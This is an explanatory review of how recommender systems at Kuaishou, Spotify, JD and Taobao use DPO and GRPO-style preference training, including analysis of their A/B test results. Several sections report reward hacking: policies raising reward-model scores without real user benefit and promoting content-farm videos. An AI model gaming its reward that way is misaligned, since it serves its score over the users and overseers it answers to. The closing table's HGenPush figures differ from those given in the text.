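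Much of the work went into varying the answers and making these labels consistent. A model listed several viewpoints on a question and then wrote an answer from each. The labelling model compared every pair of answers in both orders, and pairs were discarded if the order changed the result.

Vague descriptions also made the labels inconsistent, so the same invented user might prefer vegan cakes in one pair and a steakhouse in the next. In these cases, a model picked an answer at random and added a detail to the description so that later labels would agree with it. This reduced the labels' entropy, a measure of unpredictability, from 0.64 to 0.13. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.69. Real people's preferences are probably less predictable than the revised labels.

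The trained model takes a few of a person's own choices as input and adapts its answers to them. Singh and colleagues recruited 50 people online, who first labelled some preference pairs and then compared personalised answers with ordinary ones in an 11-question test. Participants preferred the personalised answer 68% of the time when the alternative came from the untrained model, and 72% when it came from a model with only supervised training.

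With invented users and a language model as the judge, the personalised answers had beaten the untrained model's 83% of the time, a lead of 33 points over an even split. A little over half of that lead carried over to real people, which is a good result for training data that contained no real preferences. But the study did not include a model trained on real people's preferences, so we can't tell how much was lost by using synthetic data. Participants also judged single answers on the spot, so their judgements measure momentary satisfaction at most.

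*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* also deals with text instead of item ranking, and combines real and generated examples. It compares two ways of building preference pairs to train a language model to write reviews, headlines and abstracts as a particular user would. The more obvious method uses the user's real text as the chosen output and a model's attempt as the rejected one. The other selects two generated texts from ten candidates and uses the one with more words in common with the user's real text as the chosen output. It favours pairs with a large difference in word overlap that the model did not already rank correctly. The table shows each trained model's word overlap (ROUGE-1) with what users really wrote.

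| Training | Abstracts | Product reviews | Headlines | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.367 | 0.441 | 0.224 | 0.308 |
| DPO, real text against generated text | 0.249 | 0.327 | 0.164 | 0.332 |
| DPO, two generated texts | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.264 | 0.386 |

DPO did worse than supervised fine-tuning on three of the four tasks when the chosen output was a real text, but it did best on all four when both outputs were generated. Real and generated texts probably differ in many ways unrelated to the user's style, so the model can tell them apart without learning much about the user. The comparison is confounded, though, because the rejected texts paired with real ones came from the base model, while the candidates for the fully generated pairs came from the fine-tuned model. The same overlap measure was used to select the pairs and score the results, and no user read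 the texts.

The generated pairs still depend on real data, since the user's own text determines which of the two is better. A recommender can similarly rank generated outputs by what the user later chose, as Sun and colleagues do with summaries of users' tastes.

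## How did Kuaishou deploy DPO in OneRec, and what came after it?

In early 2025, Kuaishou deployed OneRec, trained with DPO on preference pairs labelled by a reward model, in the main feed of an app with hundreds of millions of daily users. By June it had replaced DPO with reinforcement learning, and in August it described training on the responses of real users. Kuaishou ran A/B tests at each stage, so we can estimate how much preference training added to a system that already worked.

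### From good sessions to preference pairs

The first OneRec generates a session, which is the batch of videos that the app returns for one request. It takes as input 256 videos that the user watched or interacted with and generates five new ones, each as a semantic ID of three codes. The largest version of the model has about a billion parameters. Each session is a sequence of 15 codes, and DPO compares whole sessions instead of single videos.

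Training starts with supervised learning on good sessions. Deng and colleagues list several signs of a good session: the user watched at least five of the videos, spent more than a set time on them, and liked, saved or shared something.

The engineers also train a reward model on logged sessions. It processes the videos in a list together and predicts watch time, views, follows and likes. The paper doesn't give the formula for combining these four predictions into one score.

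Preference training then begins, under the name iterative preference alignment (IPA). For a random 1% of the training samples, it works as follows:

1. The current model generates 128 lists by beam search, which builds sequences one code at a time and keeps the most probable ones at each step.
2. The reward model scores all 128 lists, and the best and worst form the preference pair.
3. Training minimises the supervised loss plus a weighted DPO loss. The other 99% of samples contribute only the supervised loss.
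4. At the end of the round, a copy of the trained model becomes the reference policy and generates the lists for the next round.

The rejected list is a fairly hard negative, because it is one of the 128 lists the model rated most likely. The supervised loss acts as the likelihood term on real positives. Because the reference policy changes every round, DPO limits how far the model can drift in one round but not over many.

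Generating the lists takes most of the extra computing power. Using 1% of the samples achieved about 95% of the best observed performance, while using 5% would need five times as many GPU resources.

### Scores from the reward model that chose the pairs

Deng and colleagues compared IPA with seven other preference losses offline. They scored the generated lists using the reward model's predictions and reported a mean and a maximum for each score, apparently over the lists generated for the same user.

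| Training | Watch time, mean | Watch time, maximum | Likes, mean | Likes, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.0991 | 0.1529 | 0.0360 | 0.0660 |
| DPO | 0.1014 | 0.1595 | 0.0351 | 0.0644 |
| IPO | 0.0979 | 0.1528 | 0.0350 | 0.0654 |
| cDPO | 0.0993 | 0.1547 | 0.0355 | 0.0652 |
| rDPO | 0.1005 | 0.1555 | 0.0357 | 0.0657 |
| CPO | 0.0993 | 0.1538 | 0.0357 | 0.0659 |
| SimPO | 0.0995 | 0.1536 | 0.0360 | 0.0659 |
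| S-DPO | 0.1021 | 0.1575 | 0.0361 | 0.0659 |
| IPA | 0.1025 | 0.1933 | 0.0397 | 0.1203 |

(rDPO corrects the DPO loss for an assumed rate of wrong labels, and CPO drops the reference policy and adds a supervised term.)

The paper reports that IPA raised the maximum watch-time score by 4.04%, but this is the percentage-point difference between 0.1529 and 0.1933. The relative gain is 26%. The maximum like score rose by 82%. The mean scores rose much less, by 3% for watch time and 10% for likes.

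IPA uses the ordinary DPO loss, so its lead over DPO in the table must come from how it builds and renews its pairs. Because the paper doesn't describe the pairs the other methods used, the table is weak evidence about which loss is best.

A more serious problem is that the same reward model chose the pairs and scored the results. If it overrates some kind of video, IPA trains the policy to recommend more of them, and this registers as an improvement in the test. Random errors also put the best score about 28 seconds above the worst in the earlier example of eight equally good lists. With 128 lists, the gap would be about 52 seconds. The maximum score is especially vulnerable to error because it belongs to the list the reward model overrates most.

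Deng and colleagues conclude from the live test that OneRec has limitations on "interactive indicators, such as likes", although they give no figures. The offline test had found an 82% rise in a predicted like score, but it compared OneRec with a version of itself, while the live test compared it with Kuaishou's older multi-stage system, so the two results don't strictly conflict. Still, the offline gain didn't make likes a strength of the deployed system.

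### What did DPO add online?

The A/B test used 1% of the main feed's traffic. The table gives the change relative to the multi-stage system.

| Version | Total watch time | Average view duration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion parameters, supervised only | +0.57% | +4.26% |
| 1 billion parameters, supervised only | +1.21% | +5.01% |
| 1 billion parameters with IPA | +1.68% | +6.56% |

Preference training accounts for 0.47 percentage points of the 1.68% gain in watch time, a little over a quarter. Making the model ten times larger added 0.64 points. These are useful gains for a feed of this size, but the paper doesn't report confidence intervals or how long the test ran.

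The average time spent on each video rose much more than total watch time. If total watch time is the number of videos watched multiplied by the average time spent on each, people watched about 4.6% fewer videos with IPA, compared with 3.6% fewer without it. They may have found better videos and skipped less, or OneRec may have shown them longer ones.

### How GRPO works

The *OneRec Technical Report* (June 2025) describes a rebuilt system that generates one video at a time instead of a list and is trained with a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Kuaishou's engineers don't explain why they dropped DPO or compare the two methods. They argue more generally that a model trained only on videos the old system showed can't do better than that system, and that it should learn from rewards on its own outputs. IPA already learned from the model's own outputs to some extent, since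 each round used lists from the previous round's model.

Efficiency is a likely reason for the change. IPA generates 128 lists but trains on only two of them, without using the size of the gap between their scores, while GRPO uses every list in the group.

For each user in a random 1% sample, the current model generates *G* videos, usually 512. A new reward model gives each video a P-Score, which combines the predicted chances of a long view, a like and other responses in a way that depends on the user. GRPO then turns each score *r* into an advantage:

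$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the group for user 48213 has only four videos, with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. Training makes the last video more likely and the others less likely. If every score were a tenth as large, the advantages would be the same, so GRPO, like DPO, can promote the best video in a group even when all of them score poorly.

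The policy changes during training, so by the time it learns from a video, it may assign that video a different probability than when it generated it. If *w* is the ratio of the new probability to the old one, GRPO maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(w_iA_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big),\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i|x)}$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, a good video stops affecting the update once the model is 1.2 times as likely to generate it as when it was sampled, and a bad one stops once the model is less than 0.8 times as likely. This keeps one batch of samples from changing the policy too much.

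The formula does not cap the ratio for below-average videos. Suppose such a video had a probability of 0.001 when the model generated it, and training on other videos has since raised this to 0.02. The ratio is 20, and because the advantage is negative, the minimum selects the unclipped term. The video then affects the parameter update 20 times as strongly as it would at a ratio of 1. Kuaishou's version, early clipped GRPO (ECPO), limits the ratio for these videos to 1 + ε + δ, with δ = 0.1, which would be 1.3 in this example.

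Kuaishou also removed GRPO's usual KL penalty, because supervised training on real sessions continues alongside the reinforcement learning and keeps the model stable.

### Most of the online gain came from selection

Kuaishou's main measure is App Stay Time, the time people spend in the app, and its engineers count a change of 0.1% as significant. In a direct comparison, training with the P-Score reward raised App Stay Time by 0.26% on Kuaishou and 0.22% on Kuaishou Lite, a separate version of the app. The number of videos viewed also rose slightly.

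The main A/B test compared OneRec with the multi-stage system on 5% of traffic for a week. One group received the trained model's recommendations directly, and the other received only those the reward model picked as best.

| Measure | Kuaishou, model alone | Kuaishou, with selection | Lite, model alone | Lite, with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App Stay Time | +0.01% | +0.54% | +0.06% | +1.24% |
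| Watch time | +0.07% | +1.98% | +0.05% | +3.28% |
| Likes | −2.00% | +2.43% | −2.64% | +1.49% |
| Comments | −1.56% | +5.27% | −2.23% | +3.20% |

Without the selection step, the trained policy only matched the old system on time spent and did worse on likes and comments. That is still impressive for a single model, and Kuaishou puts OneRec's operating costs at 10.6% of the old pipeline's. But nearly all of the improvement in user behaviour came from the selection step. The policy had not learned enough from the reward model during reinforcement learning to make that step unnecessary.

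The February version had raised watch time by 1.68%, compared with 0.07% here for the model alone. The tests used different models at different times, and the June report doesn't explain the gap.

### How did the policy exploit its rewards?

The engineers also tried a simpler reward, the predicted chance that the user would view the video. When the system generated 32 candidates per request, reinforcement learning with this reward raised App Stay Time from 0.10% below the old system to 0.39% above it, but lowered the number of videos viewed from 4.2% below the old system to 9.9% below. The engineers acknowledge that a higher view rate does not necessarily mean better recommendations.

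They then compared training on samples from a frozen copy of the pre-trained model with training on samples from the current policy, which is called on-policy training. On-policy training raised the predicted view rate by 5.6% more than the frozen copy did, but App Stay Time rose by almost the same amount, at +1.56% against +1.51%. The engineers attribute this to "slight reward hacking", in which a policy's score rises without a matching real improvement.

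Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at generating valid video codes. Three codebooks of 8,192 entries each allow about 550 billion combinations, most of which don't belong to any video. After training with ECPO, fewer than half of the generated codes matched a real video. Lowering the probability of below-average videos had shifted probability to the output the model already ranked most likely, and left many valid codes about as unlikely as invalid ones. DPO can shift probability in much the same way.

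To fix this, the engineers added a second reward for valid codes. When they applied it to the five most probable of 128 outputs, those five were soon all valid, but the valid share of all 128 rose and then fell. When they applied it to five chosen at random instead, the valid share reached 95% and stayed high. This also increased App Stay Time by 0.13%.

OneRec recommended more videos from viral content farms, which mostly repost and clip other people's work, unless engineers filtered them afterwards. Kuaishou therefore reduced the reward for such videos whenever their share exceeded a target. Their exposure fell by 9.59%, while watch time and App Stay Time held steady. The reward model had not detected the problem, so people had to notice it and decide how much of this content was acceptable.

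### Rewards from real responses

By August 2025, OneRec was serving about a quarter of Kuaishou's traffic, so the company had many real user responses to the model's own recommendations. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) uses these responses in place of reward-model scores. According to the report, generating and scoring extra videos took so much compute that Kuaishou could do it for only 1% of users, and the policy could exploit errors in the reward model.

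Raw watch time would favour long videos, so the new reward compares each video with others of similar length that the same person has watched. User 48213 watched the pasta recipe for 84 seconds. If that is longer than they spent on 80% of the videos in its length group, the recipe scores about 0.8. Videos in the top quarter of a training batch get an advantage of +1, anything with explicit negative feedback gets −1, and the rest get 0, which removes them from this stage.

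The street prank therefore gets −1 even though the user watched all of it. The football clip and the guitar lesson get 0, so the method doesn't rely on a guess about why the user ignored them. It also gets no direct training signal from a video that bored a user who didn't complain. If dislikes are as rare as they are on VK, positive examples outnumber negative ones by roughly 850 to 1.

This kind of data may also help explain why Kuaishou didn't return to DPO, since reinforcement learning can use a response to a single video without pairing it with another.

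Negative examples needed another change to the loss. Many of the videos came from the old pipeline, which didn't record the probability of showing them, so the engineers set the old probability in the ratio equal to the current one. The ratio is then always 1 and clipping does nothing. The gradient for lowering a code's probability π contains the factor 1/π, which is 10,000 when π is 0.0001, so lowering the probability of an already unlikely code can destabilise the model. The new method, gradient-bounded policy optimisation (GBPO), limits the factor to 1/(1 − π), which is about 1 for the same π.

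For a positive example from the old pipeline, the gradient is the same as in supervised fine-tuning, so much of this stage amounts to extra supervised training on videos that people watched for an unusually long time, with occasional updates that make a disliked video less likely to be recommended.

The source of the examples made a large difference. When GBPO used only videos from the old pipeline, App Stay Time on Kuaishou rose by 0.165% over the system from the June report, but video views fell by 0.9% and comments by 5.0%. When a similar number of examples included OneRec's own recommendations, App Stay Time rose by 0.227%, views by 0.7% and comments by 6.4%. Kuaishou Lite showed the same pattern. Since the reward was the same in both groups, this is good evidence for on-policy training.

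There is less evidence that real responses make a better reward than a model's predictions. A second test compared the two rewards on the new architecture, again using the June system as the baseline.

| Measure | Reward model | Real responses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| App Stay Time, Kuaishou | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| App Stay Time, Lite | +0.163% | +0.213% | +0.207% |
| Likes, Kuaishou | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
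| Comments, Kuaishou | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |

The differences in App Stay Time are smaller than the 0.1% that Kuaishou considers significant. The reward model did much better on likes and comments, probably because the P-Score includes them while the new reward depends mainly on watch time. The comment figures also need caution, because the "real responses" group had the same set-up as the on-policy group in the previous test, yet comments rose by 0.9% in this test and 6.4% in the previous one.

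Using real user responses prevents the policy from exploiting a reward model's mistakes, but it could still learn to recommend videos that people watch for a long time and later regret, because the rule that converts responses into rewards would count those as successes.

Kuaishou deployed the version trained on real responses alone. It raised App Stay Time by 0.467% on Kuaishou and 0.741% on Lite over the June system, but that gain includes the effects of a new architecture and a longer viewing history. In that test, the new model handled only part of the group's requests. In a separate 1% group where it handled all of them, likes rose by 15.0% on Kuaishou and 12.8% on Lite, but views of cold-start videos, which have little or no viewing history, fell by 44.7% and 36.7%. The engineers call this a critical challenge. The test changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether the reward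 caused the fall.

### After OneRec-V2

Kuaishou's engineers still tried DPO, as well as GRPO, in the company's e-commerce recommender, which *OneMall* (2026) describes. The existing ranking model supplies rewards for 2% of the training samples.

The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) applies GRPO to a model that writes out its reasoning about a user's interests before making recommendations. A recommendation is rewarded only if it matches an item the user later engaged with, which is rare. If one recommendation in a group of 64 is a match, its advantage is about 7.9 and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.13. If none match, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

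Larger groups help, but writing a separate piece of reasoning for every recommendation is slow. OneReason therefore generates several recommendations from each piece of reasoning. It also gives misses less weight, because the model was otherwise more likely to collapse into producing invalid codes. To encourage variety, the reward is higher when recommendations from the same reasoning start with different codes. Even so, GRPO concentrated the model on a small set of confident choices, so the engineers followed it with supervised training on successful examples.

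The matching rule also brings back false negatives, because it counts as a miss any video that the user would have loved but never saw.

Other Kuaishou researchers have questioned whether preferences belong in the model's parameters at all. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*, argue that DPO and GRPO make it slow and expensive to change objectives, because each change requires more training. They leave the generator as it is and add a small reward model that scores each possible next code *j* during beam search. The search then ranks codes by

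$$\ln P(j)+\frac{R(j)}{\beta}$$

where *P* is the generator's probability and *R* is the reward. This gives the same ranking as the formula for the best policy from which DPO starts, applied to one code at a time while the system is running. If one code is three times as likely as another, then at β = 1 the less likely code overtakes it when its reward is higher by more than ln 3, or about 1.1.

The June 2025 system used its reward model to choose among finished candidates, so it couldn't recover a good video that beam search had already dropped. Scoring every code addresses this problem, and Kuaishou has deployed the method. Engineers can change the objective without retraining the generator, but any error in the reward model affects the next page a user sees.

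## What have online experiments at other companies shown?

Kuaishou tested OneRec both with and without DPO, so readers can work out DPO's contribution by subtracting one result from the other. Other companies tend to launch a new model, new item identifiers and a new training method together, and report only the combined gain.

Spotify has published a result for DPO itself. The shopping platforms JD and Taobao use on-policy successors based on GRPO, and Kuaishou's push notifications use a related method that learns from logged viewing.

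### DPO for Spotify's playlist agent

Spotify's AI Playlist turns a written request into a playlist. A language model interprets the request and decides which tools to call, such as catalogue search. A preference pair can therefore compare two ways of handling a request instead of two songs.

Spotify Research's *Personalizing Agentic AI to Users' Musical Tastes with Scalable Preference Optimization* describes a "flywheel" that combines reward models with DPO and adapts to what people listen to. Kuaishou used a similar cycle for OneRec. If a user asks for upbeat songs to cook to, the language model might generate one response that searches for upbeat pop and another that draws on artists the user already plays. A reward model trained on past listening scores both responses, and DPO trains on the better and worse of the two before the next round. These preferences are synthetic because the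 user hears at most one of the resulting playlists.

Bernd Huber, the Spotify scientist who developed the method, reports a 4% increase in listening time and a 70% reduction in erroneous tool calls in production. Spotify Research's *Transforming AI Research into Personalized Listening* gives the same 4% figure for DPO. Both reports probably describe the same experiment, so the second doesn't confirm the first.

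Huber's summary omits the control, the share of traffic and the length of the test. It is also unclear whether "listening time" covers only the agent's playlists or everything a user plays. A 4% rise is believable within one feature but would be enormous across all of Spotify, given that Kuaishou's engineers count a 0.1% change in app time as significant.

Some of the extra listening may come from the drop in tool errors. If the agent calls a search tool with a filter that doesn't exist, the request fails whatever the user's taste in music. Supervised training on correct tool calls might also have reduced these errors.

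### How much did reinforcement learning add at JD?

JD ran a more informative test on the homepage feed of its shopping app. In *GenRec*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 10% of traffic to a supervised generative recommender and another 10% to the same model after reinforcement learning, for a month. The model recommends each product by generating its semantic ID, which consists of three codes. In the supervised stage, it learns to generate a whole page of products for each customer, starting with those the customer ordered, then those they clicked, then those they only saw.

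The reinforcement learning stage, called GRPO-SR, samples several products for a customer and scores them with a reward model, because clicks and orders alone are too sparse. The policy had a way to exploit this reward model. It could produce codes of real products that scored reasonably well but had little to do with the customer's interests. A gate removes the reward from such products:

$$r_i=\mathbb{I}(s_i>\tau)\cdot r_i^{\mathrm{pref}}$$

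Here *r*ᵢ^pref is the reward model's score, between 0 and 1, and the indicator 𝕀 equals 1 when *s*ᵢ exceeds a small threshold τ and 0 otherwise. A phone case that scores 0.3 for someone shopping for saucepans keeps that reward if its *s*ᵢ exceeds τ and gets zero otherwise. The paper calls this a relevance gate but doesn't explain how *s*ᵢ is calculated.

Two other features make the policy learn from customers' real behaviour. A sampled product that the customer clicked or ordered gets the highest reward in its group, whatever the reward model predicted. The loss also includes a likelihood term on those products, like the one engineers add to DPO.

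The table shows the offline results. The hit rate is the share of test cases in which the customer's real next product was among the 50 generated. The reward columns give the score of the first product and the best score among all 50.

| Training | Hit rate, top 50 | Reward, top 1 | Reward, top 50 | Invalid codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 71.9% | 0.103 | 0.178 | 5.0% |
| GRPO | 72.5% | 0.118 | 0.186 | 6.0% |
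| GRPO-SR | 74.4% | 0.121 | 0.189 | 2.7% |
| GRPO-SR without the gate | 70.2% | 0.107 | 0.181 | 2.0% |

Without the gate, the model produces more valid codes but finds the right product less often than the supervised model does. Zou and colleagues call this reward hacking. The gate clearly helps, but their explanation doesn't fully fit. A policy that had learned to exploit the reward model should get a higher reward score, but the ungated policy, which trained directly on that score, got a lower one than the gated policy.

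In the live test, the supervised version raised clicks by 8.5% and transactions by 7.3% over JD's existing pipeline. The GRPO-SR version raised them by 9.5% and 8.7%. Reinforcement learning added about 0.9% to clicks and 1.3% to transactions over the supervised version, or roughly a tenth of the total gain in clicks and a sixth of the gain in transactions. By comparison, DPO accounted for a little over a quarter of OneRec's gain in watch time.

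Zou and colleagues report that both versions beat the existing pipeline at the usual 5% significance level, but they don't test the difference between the two versions. A gain of 8.5% would be significant even with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, while a one-point difference would need a standard error of about half a point. The error may well be that small with this much traffic over a month, but they don't report it.

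The "exposure rate", which the paper also doesn't define, rose from 48.7% to 57.3%. It may be the share of displayed products that came from GenRec. If so, the later ranking stage picked GenRec's products 18% more often after reinforcement learning, while total clicks rose by less than 1%. That could happen if the reward model and the ranker score products similarly. Reinforcement learning would then train GenRec to suggest products that the ranker scores highly, and exposure would rise even if customers liked those products no more than the earlier ones.

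### Why can a higher reward leave users unmoved?

A second JD team, which shared several members with the first, published a rare null result in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The team first combined GRPO with a supervised loss in fixed proportions, much as GRPO-SR does but without the gate. For the reward, they used click predictions from a ranking model that JD already had in use.

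Offline, this raised the predicted click score for the top ten products by 21%. In a live test from 1 to 15 March, product page views rose by 0.09%, click-through rate fell by 0.09% and dwell time rose by 0.01%, but none of these changes was statistically significant. The number of product categories that customers saw and clicked rose significantly, by about 0.15%.

The reward model's limited accuracy is part of the problem. Its AUC is about 0.76, which means it scores a clicked product above an unclicked one about 76% of the time. This is useful for sorting candidates, but reinforcement learning can exploit the many remaining errors, especially on new and rarely shown products.

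The benefit to customers also depends on the rest of the pipeline. When a later stage picks the best of many candidates, customers benefit mainly from improvements in the best ones. In GenRec's offline results, GRPO-SR raised the score of the first product by 18%, but the best score among 50 products by only 6.5%, because the supervised model already produced some high-scoring products further down its list.

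Offline scores are sometimes reliable. In a post for TensorFlow (2023), Spotify's engineers describe training music recommenders with reinforcement learning on a simulator of user responses. Their offline estimates correlated strongly with live results. The simulator was therefore a good way to tell better models from worse ones, though any single offline gain may not carry over in full.

#### Using the reward only in selected cases

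Xu and colleagues at JD looked for cases where their reward model helped. They had the policy generate 50 products, then compared how the policy and the reward model ranked the customer's actual next product. The reward model barely improved the average rank, from 15.8 to 15.3. With 128 products, it made the rank slightly worse.

The result was different when they kept only hard cases, in which the policy had placed the real product outside its top third. In these cases, the reward model improved the real product's average position from 30.1 to 18.7. The average improvement grew to 23 places when they kept only the hard cases in which the reward model put the real product in its own top third and products meant for other customers near the bottom.

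Much of this improvement follows from how they selected the cases. If the policy ranks a product low, almost any other ordering will tend to rank it higher, and a random ordering of 50 products would give an average position of 25.5. The reward model's 18.7 is better than that, so it does contain some useful information about hard cases. The 23-place difference adds nothing to this evidence, because random positions from the bottom two-thirds of one list and the top third of another differ by about 25 places on average.

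Training only where the reward model agrees with real behaviour is still a sensible idea. Their method, AdaGRPO, uses a switch, α, for each training example:

$$\mathcal{L}_i=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{supervised},i}+\lambda\,\alpha_i\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GRPO},i}$$

Suppose a customer's next click was on a rice cooker. The policy samples 50 other products for this customer. α is 1 if the cooker meets two conditions:

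1. The policy ranks it below 16th, so the model still has something to learn.
2. The reward model ranks it 16th or higher, and ranks five products sampled for other customers below 45th.

If the reward model ranks the cooker 25th, below a popular air fryer and a dozen other bestsellers, α is 0 and the example contributes only its supervised loss. In the offline analysis, about one case in nine met both conditions.

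At the end of training, AdaGRPO's top ten included the customer's real next product 11.63% of the time, compared with 11.06% for the fixed mixture, 11.01% for the supervised model and 10.39% for GRPO alone. A breakdown of the test cases into five equal-sized groups by difficulty casts some doubt on this improvement. The average across the groups is 10.71% for AdaGRPO and 10.66% for the fixed mixture, a gap of 0.05 points instead of 0.57. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

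In a live test from 24 to 31 March, AdaGRPO produced significant increases of 0.43% in product page views, 0.27% in click-through rate and 0.23% in dwell time. Xu and colleagues warn against comparing these results directly with the earlier null result, because the two tests ran in different weeks against different controls. They also don't say whether the control was a supervised version of the same model. The test is evidence that the AdaGRPO version was better than what JD was running at the time, but no online test has measured the advantage of the switch over the fixed mixture.

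They also report training on about 175,000 customer histories from one week because, with larger sets, standard GRPO exploited the reward model and found far fewer of the products customers actually wanted. They had no reliable fix yet.

### Do daily policy updates help?

Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, suggests search queries on its homepage before the customer types anything. *AIGQ* (Xu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes these suggestions as ordinary text. For each training example, the model writes eight lists. The reward for each query combines a click prediction from Taobao's ranking model, word overlap with a reference query and a length check. Each list also gets a reward for correct formatting and for avoiding repetition.

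Standard GRPO gives a whole list one score, so training can make a good suggestion less likely because other suggestions in the list were bad. AIGQ instead compares each query with the queries at the same position in the other seven lists. In the version that writes its list directly, standard GRPO reduced the offline hit rate for product categories from 43.1% to 39.1%, while comparing position by position raised it to 47.0%. Both methods reduced variety. The average number of distinct categories fell from 7.5 to 4.7 with standard GRPO and to 6.7 with Taobao's method.

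In a 30-day A/B test on Taobao, AIGQ raised click-through on search suggestions by 7.42% and the orders attributed to them by 10.31%. The number of people using search rose by only 0.20%. Taobao can attribute an order to a suggestion when a customer taps "rain boots" instead of typing it, even if the customer would have bought the boots anyway. The test covers the whole system, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

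A separate ten-day test measured the effect of daily updates, in which Taobao retrains its click model on the latest logs and then trains the policy against the new model. When the weather turns wet and customers start clicking on rain boots, the reward for suggesting them rises within a day or so. Daily updates improved click-through rate and another measure, PVR, which the paper doesn't define. The paper shows the size of the improvement only in a chart and gives no significance test.

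This is evidence for keeping the policy up to date, but it doesn't show that the updates have to use reinforcement learning. A policy given daily supervised training on new clicks would also learn about the rain boots. A third group trained that way would have shown whether reinforcement learning was necessary.

### Preference training for push notifications

Kuaishou sends push notifications that recommend a video to bring people back to the app. In *HGenPush*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model on which notifications people tapped. Training on taps alone rewards clickbait, so they added a module that also learns from what users did afterwards.

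The module compares outcomes for the same user, so it belongs to the wider family of preference optimisation, although it doesn't use DPO or preference pairs. It takes up to 50 videos from the session that followed the tap and gives each one points by fixed rules. A video gets 2 points if the user watched enough of it, and 1 for a like, follow, share or comment. It loses 2 if the user soon left it, 5 for a dislike and 10 for a report. The module then converts the points into advantages within the session, as GRPO does within a group.

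Suppose user 48213 taps a notification, then watches and likes a pasta recipe (3 points), abandons a football clip (−2), and watches but reports a street prank (2 − 10 = −8). The average score is −2.33, and the advantages are 1.19, 0.07 and −1.26. Training makes the recipe more likely and the prank less likely. It also makes the football clip slightly more likely, because the report lowered the average below the clip's score.

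Other recommenders probably chose most of the videos in these sessions, so the training is largely off-policy. The loss includes a ratio of the policy's current and earlier probabilities, but neither is the probability that Kuaishou's feed showed the video, so the ratio doesn't correct for exposure bias.

Liang and colleagues report that, without this module, the model trained on taps raised daily active users by 0.126%, click-through by 0.998% and time in the app by 0.095% compared with Kuaishou's existing notification system. Adding the module increased these gains to 0.153%, 1.075% and 0.145%. The extra 0.027 percentage points in daily active users would be around 100,000 people on a platform with 400 million daily users. The module also raised the time people spent playing the recommended videos by 0.43%, likes by 0.75% and shares by 7.57%.

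Despite these gains, offline accuracy fell slightly. The share of cases where the right video was among the top 100 candidates went from 39.6% to 39.4%. Judged by an offline test alone, the module would have seemed marginally harmful, the reverse of what happened with JD's fixed mixture. The offline test only checks which notification video the user tapped, so a model gets no credit for finding videos that people enjoy after the tap.

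The final version, which also recommends creators the user follows closely, raised time in the app by 0.148%. The paper gives an unexplained number in brackets after each result, here 0.75. If these numbers are p-values, the increase isn't statistically significant.

### Reading a company's A/B test

The headline figure usually reflects much more than preference training. GenRec's 9.5% also includes the effects of a new kind of model, new identifiers and a new supervised objective. Shopify's home-feed test had the same limitation. To measure the effect of preference training alone, a test should compare two versions that differ only in that stage, ideally at the same time and against the same control. JD's GenRec test comes closest to this. Kuaishou's notification results include suitable versions, but the paper doesn't state the traffic, the dates or whether the versions ran at the same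 time.

Even clean randomised tests are short, so they miss effects that appear after they end. AdaGRPO's successful test lasted eight days. People may click on recommendations for a week just because they are unfamiliar, and a system that gradually bores or annoys its users may look fine for a month.

Companies also choose which measures to report, and they mostly report the ones they trained for. Shares earn points in Kuaishou's notification reward, so an increase in sharing shows that training worked as intended, but it is weaker evidence that users were better off. Reporting many measures also makes a false positive more likely. If a change has no effect and a company checks six independent measures at the 5% level, it has a 26% chance of finding at least one significant result. JD's fixed mixture had two significant results out of six, which a less candid team could have presented as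 a success for variety.

Companies don't publish most of their failed experiments, which inflates the published gains. JD's null result was published only because a successful version followed it. Suppose a method truly raises engagement by 0.1%, and each A/B test measures this with a standard error of 0.1%. Only about one test in six would show a significant increase, and the average gain in those tests would be about 0.25%. If companies published only those, readers would think the method was two and a half times as effective as it is.

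Outside researchers can't easily check these results because they would need each company's users, logs and ranking pipeline. None of the four papers reports a replication by an independent group. The two JD papers share several authors and probably much of the same infrastructure, so they are less independent of each other than they look.

Small gains from preference training are nevertheless plausible. Separate comparisons at JD and Kuaishou both showed improvements, and a 1% increase in transactions is worth a lot to a large retailer. The evidence is much better for adding some form of preference training to a supervised generative recommender than for choosing DPO over its successors, because none of these companies has published a live comparison of DPO with those successors.

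| | Spotify AI Playlist | JD GenRec | JD AdaGRPO | Taobao AIGQ | Kuaishou HGenPush |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Tool calls that build a playlist | Products | Products | Search suggestions | Notification videos |
| Source of preferences | Reward model trained on listening | Reward model, plus real clicks and orders | Click predictions, used only in selected cases | Click predictions and text rules | Fixed points for behaviour after a tap |
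| Method | DPO | GRPO successor, on-policy | GRPO successor, on-policy | GRPO successor, on-policy | Group-relative, on logged viewing |
| Control | Not stated by Huber | Existing pipeline | Production system at the time | Not specified for the full system; no daily updates in the second test | Existing notification system |
| Traffic | Not stated by Huber | 10% per version | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
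| Duration | Not stated by Huber | One month | 8 days | 30 days; 10 days for daily updates | Not stated |
| Outcome | Listening time +4%, tool errors −70% | Clicks +9.5%, transactions +8.7% | Product page views +0.43%, click-through +0.27% | Click-through +7.42%, attributed orders +10.31% | Daily users +0.181%, click-through +1.577% |
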